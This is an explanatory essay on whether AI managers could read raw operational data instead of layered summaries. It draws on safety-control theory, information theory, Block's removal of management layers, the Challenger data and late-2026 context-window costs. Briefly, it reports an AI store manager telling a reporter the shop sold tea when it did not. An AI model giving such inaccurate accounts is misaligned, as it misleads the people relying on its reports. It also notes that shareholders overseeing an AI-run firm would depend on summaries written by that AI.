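# Can AI managers read raw operational data instead of summaries?

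## Why managers work from summaries, and what an AI manager might change

Operational data are the records an organisation produces as it works, such as sensor readings, log entries, maintenance tickets and messages between staff. The managers of a large organisation see very little of this material in its original form. They set budgets and give orders based on a dashboard, a weekly report and a list of open incidents, because no person can read every record that a refinery or a hospital produces. But each time somebody condenses many records into a few, they leave out information, which occasionally includes a warning.

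Language models, the AI systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, read far faster than people do. A few businesses have begun to let them manage, and some people argue that an AI manager could skip the layers of reporting and read the records directly. Whether this would work depends on where information gets lost between an event and a decision. Safety engineers have studied that path for decades, mostly by working backwards from accidents.

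### Control, feedback and the process model

Much of the vocabulary comes from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. A hazardous process stays safe as long as something keeps it within certain limits. In one of her examples, a chemical reactor needs cooling water flowing through its condenser whenever catalyst goes in. A mechanical interlock, software, or an operator at a panel can enforce that rule. The operator works under an operations manager who writes the procedures, and the manager works under company management, which is in turn overseen by regulators and legislatures. This whole hierarchy of controllers, from the equipment to the legislatures, is called the safety control structure.

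In a handbook on analysing real systems, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a controller as anything that makes decisions about a process, whether a thermostat or a chief executive. Its commands, which they call control actions, travel down to the process, and feedback travels back up. Most controllers both give and receive commands. For example, the automation in an airliner commands the brakes and engines, takes commands from the pilots and reports back to them. Leveson and Thomas warn that an upward arrow in a diagram of such a system shows only that a feedback channel exists, not that anyone will send accurate feedback in time.

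Leveson holds that every controller, human or automated, needs a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. A thermostat's model has two variables, the current temperature and the target, while an air traffic controller's has a great many. Feedback updates the model, and the controller chooses its commands using only that model. A decision can therefore be sensible given the model and still wreck the plant if the model is wrong.

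The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can fail even when every part works as specified. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground. Unfolding the legs in flight also set off those sensors. Engineers expected this noise, but according to Leveson and Thomas, nobody had included it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software should not have been running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. Leveson also gives a human example, in which the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship out of harbour, mistakenly believing that its doors were closed.

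Managers far from the equipment have process models too. Leveson's refinery manager needs to know how well the safety equipment is currently maintained, how well trained the workforce is, and whether people follow the safety rules. The chief executive of the oil company that owns the refinery has a much less detailed model of that site but needs a broader one that covers the safety of all the company's assets. Deciding how to divide a maintenance budget among thirty refineries takes a different kind of model from deciding whether to restart one unit, so managers would still need some summarizing even if reading the raw data took no effort.

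### How feedback shrinks on the way up

The running example is an invented chemical plant, managed for now by a person. It has 10,000 sensors, each read once a second, which makes 864 million readings a day. Its 1,000 staff write logs and send messages.

A thermometer on reactor 3, for example, might produce 86,400 readings a day. The control system sounds an alarm whenever a reading exceeds a limit, say 90°C. When the alarm sounds twice during one shift, the shift supervisor writes in the log, "High temperature on reactor 3, two alarms, cleared after increasing cooling water." At the end of the month, a safety engineer counts the alarms across the plant and sends the plant manager the total, 41, down from 47 the month before. Each of these steps is aggregation, which means replacing many records with fewer by counting, averaging, selecting or summarising.

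Suppose that scale has been building up inside a cooling line, and that reactor 3 has been spending longer every night at 88 or 89 degrees. Those readings are under the limit, so they set off no alarm and don't appear in the log, and the monthly figure improves. Everyone has reported accurately, but in the plant manager's process model the cooling is in good order, so the manager approves a larger batch. The organisation has failed in the same way as the Mars Polar Lander did.

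Engineers call aggregation lossy when it discards information that a decision needs and that nobody can recover from what is left. A monthly count of alarms is good enough for working out how many operators the control room needs at night, but useless for judging the condition of a cooling line. Whether a summary is good enough depends on what it is for, and the people who design the monthly report usually have to guess, well in advance, which decisions it will inform.

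Judgements are harder to handle than numbers. The supervisor's line in the log also contains a judgement, that low water flow caused the alarms. Perhaps the supervisor was 70 per cent sure of it. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, a founding text of organisation theory, called this process "uncertainty absorption": people draw conclusions from evidence and report the conclusions without the evidence. The next reader cannot reconstruct the doubt, so the conclusion is treated as fact, and two levels further up it is an input to a spreadsheet. Nobody has lied, but the supervisor has in effect made part of the plant manager's decision without either of them noticing.

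Summarising is only one way information gets lost before it reaches managers. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found organisational barriers at NASA that had blocked critical safety information and stifled professional differences of opinion, problems that a shorter or longer report would not have fixed.

The standard explanation for why managers rely on summaries is that the human mind is limited. Jay Galbraith's paper *Organization Design* starts from Herbert Simon's theory of cognitive limits and uses it to explain why an organisation's form is related to how uncertain its tasks are. If the limits of human attention do explain the layers, an AI manager with different limits might need different layers, or fewer.

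Leveson's account gives a second reason for delegating, unrelated to attention. Feedback takes time to move up an organisation, so organisations commonly hand decisions to lower levels, which receive it sooner. In a public water supply, a chlorine reading gives a quick hint of contamination, and a laboratory analysis gives a more accurate answer later. A manager who reads faster still has to wait for the laboratory result.

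### AI managers so far

An AI manager, as the term is used here, is an AI system that sets goals, allocates work or supervises others from above the level where the work gets done. The others may be people, machines or further AI systems. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, has put several into real businesses:

- Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where, Fortune (2026) reports, it hired two full-time workers whom Andon Labs formally employs.
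- Mona manages a café in Stockholm and orders its stock, as Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relates.

Each operation has a lead agent, which Fortune likens to a mechanical chief executive, and sub-agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. A sub-agent is a model instance that does part of a task and reports back, so even these tiny firms have an AI reporting layer.

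AI managers also have process models that can be wrong. In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The feedback that corrected the error came from people in the kitchen. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna told a reporter the shop sold tea, which it does not.

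Leveson's framework carries over fairly easily to such systems because it does not require controllers to be human. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it directly to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (STAMP is Leveson's accident model, and STPA is the hazard analysis method built on it). They point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process in the same organisation, and that such arrangements can produce risk even when every component behaves as intended.

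Uncertainty absorption also occurs between AI agents. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes handoffs in which the first agent may have spread its belief over several possible actions or readings of the evidence, but the standard format has room only for its choice. A near-certainty and a coin toss can produce the same output, so the second agent proceeds with a confidence that the first never had. The paper's remedy is to send the uncertainty along with the result, so that the receiving agent can ask for clarification, try again or check. A company that replaced its human reporting layers with AI agents and changed nothing else would still have the problem March and Simon described.

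The best-known decision by an AI manager so far is a dismissal, which Perrigo reported for *Time* in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) notes that Luna, the AI manager, issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, which humans then reviewed and carried out. Luna had written an attendance policy itself, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind it of its own rules. The employee handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026). Although Luna could read the written policy in seconds, the policy had no effect for a while.

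A language model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word log entry is roughly 400 tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the model's own working notes. A document outside the window has no effect on the answer unless something prompts the system to load it back in.

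### What "bandwidth" can mean

People who expect AI managers to do better than human ones often point to bandwidth, meaning how much material a manager can take in per unit of time, whether or not it uses the material well. The word covers several things that can go wrong separately. To distinguish them, suppose an AI manager runs the chemical plant. It sets production targets, schedules maintenance, assigns work to the 1,000 staff and can order a reactor shut down. One night an operator walking past reactor 3 hears the cooling pump running rough.

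A manager can't read data that was never recorded. The pump may have no vibration sensor, and the operator may say nothing. A raw signal is a record as first made, before anyone selects or condenses it, but somebody still chose earlier what it would record. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Leveson recounts, operators commanded a valve to move and received feedback that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve, so a manager that read every instance of it would still not have known the valve's actual position.

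An AI manager may not have access to the raw data. An operator's note may be in a paper notebook, or in the ticket system of a maintenance contractor who hasn't given the plant's AI a login. Reading faster doesn't help, because the obstacles are permissions, contracts and old software.

Even if the note is in the plant's own system, it may not fit in the context window alongside that day's 864 million sensor readings and everything else the staff wrote. If it doesn't all fit, something has to select what goes in, and selection is a form of aggregation. Luna seems to have had this problem with its handbook, which it could access but which had dropped out of its context window.

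An AI manager may have the note about the pump in its context window, word for word, when it approves the larger batch, and still decide exactly as it would have without the note. The same can happen to a human manager who has skimmed a long report before a meeting.

The same mistake can arise at different points in this chain and need different remedies. Mona may have ordered the eggs because nobody had provided a list of the café's equipment, or the list may have been in view without affecting the order. A larger context window would not have fixed either problem. It directly affects whether material fits in view. Most of the disagreement about AI managers is over how much it helps with the rest of the chain, which is still an open question.

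The next sections begin with access and capacity, where a faster reader has the most to offer. They then cover whether a language model uses the information in its context, what happens when it starts writing its own summaries, and events that were never recorded. They end with the weighing that a manager would still have to do to make a decision, even after reading everything.

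## The argument that AI managers can skip the summaries

One argument for direct reading is that a manager needs fewer layers of summaries when each reader can handle more reports. Suppose each of the chemical plant's 10,000 sensors comes with one short report a day, and a person can properly read ten reports and condense them into one. The plant then needs 1,000 people to read the original reports, 100 to read their summaries, ten to read the summaries those 100 write, and a manager at the top. That is 1,111 readers in four layers, which is more than the plant's entire staff of 1,000. If each reader could handle 1,000 reports, two layers would be enough, and a manager who could handle all 10,000 would need no other readers.

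Modest gains in reading speed help much less. Doubling each reader's capacity from ten reports to twenty still leaves four layers, because three layers can cover only 8,000 reports. The argument works only if the reader is hundreds of times faster than a person, which is why it has become popular only since language models arrived.

### What each layer loses

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how layers of management limit a company's growth. In the model, only a fixed fraction of what subordinates do at each level serves their superior's aims, and the fractions multiply from level to level. Adding a level lets the firm employ more people but wastes more of their effort, and at some size further growth is no longer profitable. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from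 the previous person's copy, until it had turned into a cat.

The same multiplication works for reports on their way up. Assume that 80 per cent of what matters survives each time somebody reads a batch of reports, including when the top manager does it:

| Reports each reader can handle | Layers | Readers | Share that reaches the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 64% |
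| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The 80 per cent is an illustration, and real losses seem to depend heavily on the kind of information. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to see how well methods of control carry from one level of management to the next. Control by results, where a boss judges people on their output, passed through three levels with fairly little loss. Control by watching how people work showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depends on local conditions. The study measured control, not reporting, but it suggests that a plant's production totals might reach the top almost intact through several layers, while knowledge of how the night crew actually runs reactor 3 might be lost at the first. Removing layers would then mainly help preserve what is known about the night crew, provided that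 somebody had written it down.

The table also assumes that someone reading 10,000 reports retains as much of each as someone reading ten. If the AI manager retains only 41 per cent, it does no better than the four layers of people, though it's presumably cheaper. The percentages also don't show which information is lost. A decent supervisor discards repetitive material and passes on whatever looks odd, and retaining 41 per cent of the information is more useful than retaining 80 per cent if only the 41 per cent includes the rough-sounding pump.

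### Why raw data can't be worse, in theory

Information theory and statistics give the argument a firmer base than invented percentages. Take 1,000 nights on reactor 3. On 100 of them scale has built up in the cooling line, and on the other 900 the line is clear. Each morning the manager decides whether to run a larger batch, which earns $10,000 if the line is clear and loses $50,000 if it isn't. The temperature record for each night follows one of three patterns:

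| Temperature during the night | Nights with a clear line | Nights with a scaled line |
|---|---|---|
| Cool throughout | 760 | 10 |
| Hours at 88 or 89°C, no alarm | 50 | 70 |
| Above 90°C, alarm sounds | 90 | 20 |

A manager who knows only whether an alarm sounded should run the batch after the 890 quiet nights and skip it after the 110 nights with an alarm. This earns $8.1 million and loses $4 million, for a net profit of $4.1 million. Running every batch without any data would have made $4 million, so the alarm log adds only $0.1 million. A manager who sees the temperatures runs the batch only after the 770 cool nights and makes $7.1 million.

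A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers the general case. Let X be the condition of the cooling line, Y the temperature record, and Z anything someone works out from Y without looking at the line again. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The theorem is that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing a record can't add information about the thing it describes. In the example, the temperature patterns carry about 0.20 bits per night about the line's condition, while the alarm log carries about 0.006.

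More bits don't automatically lead to better decisions, but a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s connects information to the quality of decisions. If someone with the raw record could produce the summary from it, adding random noise if necessary, then the raw record is at least as good as the summary for every decision-maker, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to gain or lose. This half of the theorem is easy to prove, because a manager with the temperatures can always work out the alarm log and then do what a manager with only the log would have done.

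If nobody could produce either of two reports from the other, each is better than the other for some decision. So there is usually no monthly report that is best for every decision, and a manager who keeps the raw record doesn't have to choose one in advance.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision-maker has free and unlimited processing and makes the best possible use of the available information. In the example, the temperatures are worth $3,000 a night more than the alarm log. If reading and interpreting them costs more than that, the manager should stick with the log. A manager who has the temperatures but overlooks the warm nights gains nothing from them.

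The theorem also covers only summaries that could be derived from the records. The shift supervisor's log could not be, because a note such as "pump sounds rough" adds information that no thermometer registered. An AI manager that gave up the log to read 10,000 sensors could therefore end up knowing less about the plant. The theorem supports giving the manager the raw data in addition to the summaries.

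### A chief executive in thousands of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest version of the argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), an essay he wrote with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a Google whose workers and managers are all AIs. The real chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gets "filtered reports and dashboards" about a company of some 200,000 people. An AI version of Pichai would have a bandwidth "capped only by the number of TPUs you give him" (Google's own AI chips). Its copies would replace 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed change to the code and answer every customer's message. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central copy alone.

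Part of the expected benefit comes from shared aims rather than faster reading. Patel expects copies to have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for employees pursuing their own interests at their employer's expense, because they would share the original's aims. A human manager might hide a delay to protect a bonus, and a superior who read faster wouldn't necessarily find out. If copies did share one set of aims, this distortion would disappear. Whether they would is a question about how the AIs behave, separate from how much they can read.

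But this firm would still use summaries. Each of the 30,000 copies follows its own part of the business, and what they learn has to reach whoever makes the decision. Patel gives that job to a central "mega-Sundar", which would absorb the copies' experience through "explicit summaries", shared latent representations or direct changes to its weights. Sharing latent representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally before it produces words, might well lose less information than writing a memo. Explicit summaries, however, are what direct reading was supposed to replace. In a footnote, Patel even suggests that AIs may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because the bottleneck forces them to compress information "into actual insight".

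Patel presents all this as casual speculation and is 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The argument is about future systems that can do basically anything a human can, so Mona's eggs don't count against it. Patel also expects the information gap to reappear higher up, between AIs that "suddenly know everything" and shareholders who know roughly nothing. A human board would still rely on summaries, written by the AI it was overseeing.

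### Block's attempt to remove its layers

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is attempting something along these lines with today's models. In February 2026 it laid off about 4,000 people, 40 per cent of its staff. On 31 March its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia published an essay on the thinking behind the new structure (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*).

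Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, describe hierarchy as a way of routing information between people who can each manage only three to eight others. The Roman army organised its soldiers into groups of eight, 80, 480 and about 5,000, and the commander at each level collected information from below and relayed decisions from above. Railway companies adopted the military structure in the 19th century, after trains had started to collide. In their account, every large organisation since has faced the same trade-off: giving each leader fewer people to manage requires more layers, which slow the information down.

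Block wants to replace its management layers with what Dorsey and Botha call a company world model, a continuously updated picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. In Leveson's terms, this moves the process model from managers' heads into software. The plan depends on all work leaving records. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, designs and code already exist in machine-readable form. A second model, of Block's customers, draws on their payments, because Dorsey and Botha consider money "the most honest signal in the world".

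That premise is plausible for a remote software company, though even there two engineers can settle something on a call that nobody records. It doesn't hold for a chemical plant, where an operator can hear a pump running rough without creating a record.

Dorsey and Botha leave a good deal to people. Staff at the "edge" of the company pick up what the model can't perceive, such as trust and "the feeling in a room". They also handle novel situations, ethical decisions and decisions where a mistake could destroy the company. Block keeps specialists, people who are responsible for a particular problem for a period such as 90 days, and "player-coaches" who train colleagues while doing the work themselves. With the last two roles, Dorsey and Botha concede that middle managers did more than pass information along, since somebody still has to develop the staff and answer for results, however good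 the world model is.

This may also explain why earlier attempts at flat organisations disappointed. Dorsey and Botha mention Zappos, which abolished management titles and lost many of its staff, and Valve, whose flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They think these attempts failed because no technology could route information in place of managers. Employees may also have missed the other things managers do, in which case AI would fix only part of the problem.

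In a later podcast interview, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, the host suggested that AI would make most of the decisions in such a company, and both men disagreed. Dorsey said that the AI helps people make decisions with more context. On that description, Block's world model informs human managers but is not yet an AI manager. It also doesn't give them raw data. Dorsey would like board members to question the company's AI instead of sitting through slides, but its answers are summaries too. Board members can choose their questions on the day, which is an advantage over slides, but they still don't see the thousands of messages behind each answer.

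Dorsey also told Sequoia that there were at most about five people between him and any other employee. He aimed to cut that to two or three within the year and ideally to none, with all 6,000 staff reporting to him. If the hierarchy branched evenly, five intermediate levels would mean about four direct reports per manager, three would mean eight or nine, and two would mean about eighteen. Eighteen is a lot by the Roman standard, but Munis notes that Meta's AI team has fifty employees per manager. Block could therefore reach its target for the year with human managers, though they would be stretched. Only the final step, to no layers, would really test whether software can do the routing.

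Block's results since the layoffs have been good, but they are weak evidence for the argument. Its *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many production code changes as in January. There were probably far fewer engineers by then, and if Block cut them in the same proportion as other staff, total changes rose by about half. Incidents after a code change fell by over 70 per cent from the year before, which Block credits to both AI and a broader reliability effort.

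The letter's most relevant example is Builderbot, a tool that checks proposed code changes against a broad view of the company's systems. Block reports that in early April Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90 per cent of change requests, and that Builderbot was making 15 per cent of production changes almost by itself, with a person making the final decision to release them. These tools read the raw material directly, on a scale no human engineering manager could match. But code is about the most favourable case there is, because it is entirely on record and engineers can usually run it to find out whether a change has broken something.

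By June AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all production code changes, according to Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and in July the company launched Buzz, a collaboration system it hopes will "reduce coordination drag". In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22 per cent while spending on product development fell 11 per cent. A Taiwanese business report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), takes this as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the layoffs, and adds that Block has begun selling its internal tools to other companies.

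There are more ordinary explanations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the quarter's 92 per cent rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, and a company can increase its lending without removing management layers. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported in March that some people suspected the company was using AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting. Profits and code counts can't settle the question. It would be more useful to compare how quickly and accurately bad news reached the people who could act on it, before and after the layers were removed.

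### When central control pays

A headquarters that can read everything might still do better to leave decisions to people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model that choice for a company with a headquarters and N local managers, each of whom runs one asset, such as a café in a chain. Managers who own their cafés work harder to improve them because they keep more of the proceeds. Headquarters, on the other hand, can coordinate the cafés, which makes everybody's effort more productive. The outcome depends on three more quantities:

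- λ is the gain from coordination. A value of 1.5 means that a manager's extra effort is worth 50 per cent more when headquarters directs the cafés together.
- α is local autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of the value of that effort, leaving coordination aside, that the manager could realise without headquarters.
- K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in time to coordinate them.

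If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more total value whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The condition compares the managers' total incentives under each arrangement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, under which people are paid according to what they add to every group that could form. What a manager adds in partnership with headquarters then has a weight of Φ = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), and what the manager could add alone has a weight of one half. When headquarters owns everything, only the K cafés that it processes count towards the partnership term, each multiplied by λ, so the total is ΦKλ. When the managers own the cafés, all N count without the multiplier, but the managers could also work alone, so the total is N(Φ + α/2). Central ownership is better if ΦKλ is larger than N(Φ + α/2), and dividing both sides by ΦK gives the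 formula.

With 100 cafés and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can process ten cafés (K = 10) needs λ to exceed about 15.1, meaning coordination would have to make effort about fifteen times as productive. The threshold falls to about 3.0 at K = 50 and 1.51 at K = 100, so most of the fall comes well before headquarters can process every café. This is the most defensible form of the bandwidth argument.

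Once K reaches N, more reading capacity has no effect. In a chain where coordination raises productivity by only 20 per cent, λ is 1.2 and the condition fails however much headquarters can read. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central control might still be better there, though the formula gives no reason to expect it.

The larger problem is how the model treats reading. K counts each café as either processed or not, so headquarters in the model can't half understand a café, or read all of its records and miss the line about the broken freezer. But a summary is a way of partly processing everything, so the model can't compare following ten cafés in full with following a hundred in outline, which is the choice most managers face. The cafés are also identical, so it makes no difference which ones headquarters leaves out, though in a chemical plant the choice of what to leave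 out matters a great deal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some early support for their prediction in retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide which items each shop would stock. Both companies centralised using narrow, standard records such as sales and customer traffic. Having the right few numbers quickly seems to have mattered more to headquarters than being able to read everything a shop produced.

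The paper also argues that AI can turn local know-how into data that headquarters can use, in answer to Friedrich Hayek's claim that such knowledge can't be gathered in one place. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also pass know-how from headquarters to local owners. A franchise's headquarters has extensive expertise in marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local owner does is already in the franchise manual. If AI can package that expertise, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb adds that AI may let one person do the work of a department, and that it may spread so widely that large organisations have no advantage in using it.

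Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the same logic can favour local decisions, but they expect decisions to be made centrally where assets depend heavily on one another. They also expect decisions to stay local where messages would take too long to arrive. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, and sometimes more than twenty, so a rover has to make its own decisions even if the computer on Earth is far more capable.

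Goldfarb's objection applies to the plant as well. An AI system that can read every record on the site could work for the shift supervisor, who is near the reactor, just as easily as for the plant manager. This ability weakens the case for layers that only relay information, but it doesn't settle who should make the decision. Block's plan combines central and local elements, since Dorsey and Botha want a single central model that lets people at the edge act without waiting for instructions.

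### The sixteen flights left off the chart

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* looks like a good case for reading raw data directly, because the people who approved the launch did not take important existing data into account. On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's launch. The forecast was 31°F, just below freezing. The concern was that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints and make them seal less well.

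The participants considered the seven earlier flights on which O-rings in those joints had shown heat damage. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with damage at both ends of that range, so they showed no obvious trend. The analysis left out the flights with no damage, treating them as uninformative. Thiokol's engineers argued for waiting, but when NASA officials challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

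All sixteen undamaged flights took off at 66°F or warmer. With those flights included, the record shows damage on all four launches below 66°F and on only three of the nineteen others. Teaching material from the University of Waterloo uses the case to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) re-analysed all 23 flights and found strong evidence that temperature mattered. It estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so the 31°F figure is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error, but the engineers only needed enough evidence to justify a delay.

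None of this required much reading, since the temperatures and damage counts for 23 flights fit on one page and the methods were ordinary. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's hazard analysis after the accident included a trend analysis of the O-rings in an appendix, simply as an example of applicable techniques. In Blackwell's terms, the full table was more informative than the chart of seven flights, because anyone could have made the chart from the table but not the reverse.

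*Challenger* therefore shows the danger of selecting which data to present, and scarce bandwidth had little to do with it. An AI manager given only the seven-flight chart would have had the same seven points, however large its context window. To do better, it would have needed access to the records of the other flights and a reason to fetch them. It might well have asked for them, since checking what a chart leaves out takes a language model very little effort at any hour, but anyone on the call could have asked too.

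## How much an AI manager can read: context, compute, cost and delay

Unlike the shuttle's flight record, one day of the chemical plant's records doesn't fit in any current model's context window. How much an AI manager would have to leave out depends on the size of the window, the price of reading the records and how soon the plant needs an answer.

### Windows and prices in late 2026

The leading models can take in about a million tokens at once, or 750,000 words, the length of roughly ten novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's previous flagship. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same window but accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input because the model needs the rest for its answer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists a million tokens for the mid-range model of that name, and a price tracker's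 page, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), lists the same for Anthropic's top public model. Windows have grown quickly. OpenAI's flagship in December 2025 had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2*.

Developers charge by the token, so the cost of reading a day of the invented plant's data depends on how many tokens it contains. A generous estimate is that each of the 1,000 staff writes 5,000 words a day in logs, tickets and messages, which comes to about 6.7 million tokens in total. The day's 864 million sensor readings come to 4.3 billion tokens at five tokens each. Five is a low estimate that allows for a number and a separator, and assumes that the sensor's name and the time appear once at the edge of a table instead of beside every reading.

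The prices below are from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and its page on Sonnet, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and, for GPT-5.6 Luna, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

| Model | Input price per million tokens | One day of staff writing | One day of sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $53 | $34,560 |
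| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $53 | $34,560 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $27 | $17,280 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $20 | $12,960 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $13 | $8,640 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $13 | $8,640 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.33 | $864 |

These figures cover reading only. Output tokens, including those for the models' private reasoning, cost about five times as much as input tokens. If Fable used 20,000 tokens to reason about each full window of sensor readings, the daily bill would rise by about a tenth.

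### Staff writing and sensor readings are different problems

A person reading 250 words a minute would need 333 hours to read one day of the staff's writing. The best available models can read it for $53. The bandwidth argument is therefore basically right about the cost of reading text that people write, and a plant that could afford a human manager could afford to have an AI read every message on the site.

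A day of the staff's writing would fill about seven context windows, so one window holds about three and a half hours of it if they write at an even pace around the clock. A year's writing would fill more than 2,400. The manager can read all of it at some point, but it can't have the operator's note from March in the same window as tonight's log unless something picks out that note.

The sensors are a much bigger problem because they produce 50,000 tokens a second, enough to fill a million-token window every 20 seconds. Reading them with one of the two most expensive models would cost $12.6 million a year. It is possible, though, because the standard limits for GPT-6 Astra range from 500,000 to 40 million tokens a minute, depending on the customer's tier, and the plant's sensors produce three million. A company with thirty such plants would need 90 million, more than the highest tier allows.

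Most of that money would be wasted. The thermometer on reactor 3 produces 432,000 tokens a day, which Fable can read for about $3.50. In the earlier example, seeing the temperatures instead of the alarm log was worth $3,000 a night, so reading that thermometer in full is well worth it. But very few of the other 9,999 sensors will produce anything as valuable on a given day, and most will repeat the same number for hours. A manager that knew which sensors mattered could read them for a few hundred dollars, but it is hard to know that in advance, and the designers of the monthly report had the same problem.

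Paying a language model to read digits one after another also seems odd when an ordinary program can calculate how long reactor 3 spent above 88°C each night for a tiny fraction of a cent. The model can write that program itself, but this brings back aggregation, because the manager then sees the program's result instead of the readings.

### Why long inputs cost more than their length suggests

Doubling the amount of text a model reads more than doubles the computation, because of a mechanism called attention, even though a fixed price per token only doubles the cost.

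For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the token's own key and the key of every earlier token, scoring how relevant each one is. The model then averages the values of these tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passes the result on. This is how the word "it" in a maintenance log can pick up information from "cooling pump" two pages earlier.

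An input of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. For 1,000 tokens that is 500,500, and for 2,000 it is 2,001,000, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons. A million tokens need about 500 billion. The model repeats these comparisons several times in each of its layers.

The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the input's length, so on short inputs the comparisons add little to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model whose design is public, a rough calculation suggests that the comparisons take more computation than everything else combined once the input passes about 100,000 tokens. At a million tokens, well beyond what Meta built that model to handle, they would take about nine times as much.

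Memory is a second limit. The model has to keep the keys and values of everything it has read, because it needs them to produce each new token. In Llama 3.1 70B these take up about 328 kilobytes per token, far more than the few letters a token stands for. A million tokens would need 328 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100s, widely used and expensive AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. The model also has to read all the stored keys and values again for every token of its answer.

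Some price lists reflect these costs. OpenAI charges twice the normal input rate for the whole request when a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, and TrustList reports the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google charges double for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. At the doubled rate, filling Astra's window would cost the plant $69,120 a day, twice the figure in the table. Sending the readings in pieces of 272,000 tokens would avoid the surcharge, but each piece would cover about five seconds, so the model would never compare a temperature with one from a minute earlier.

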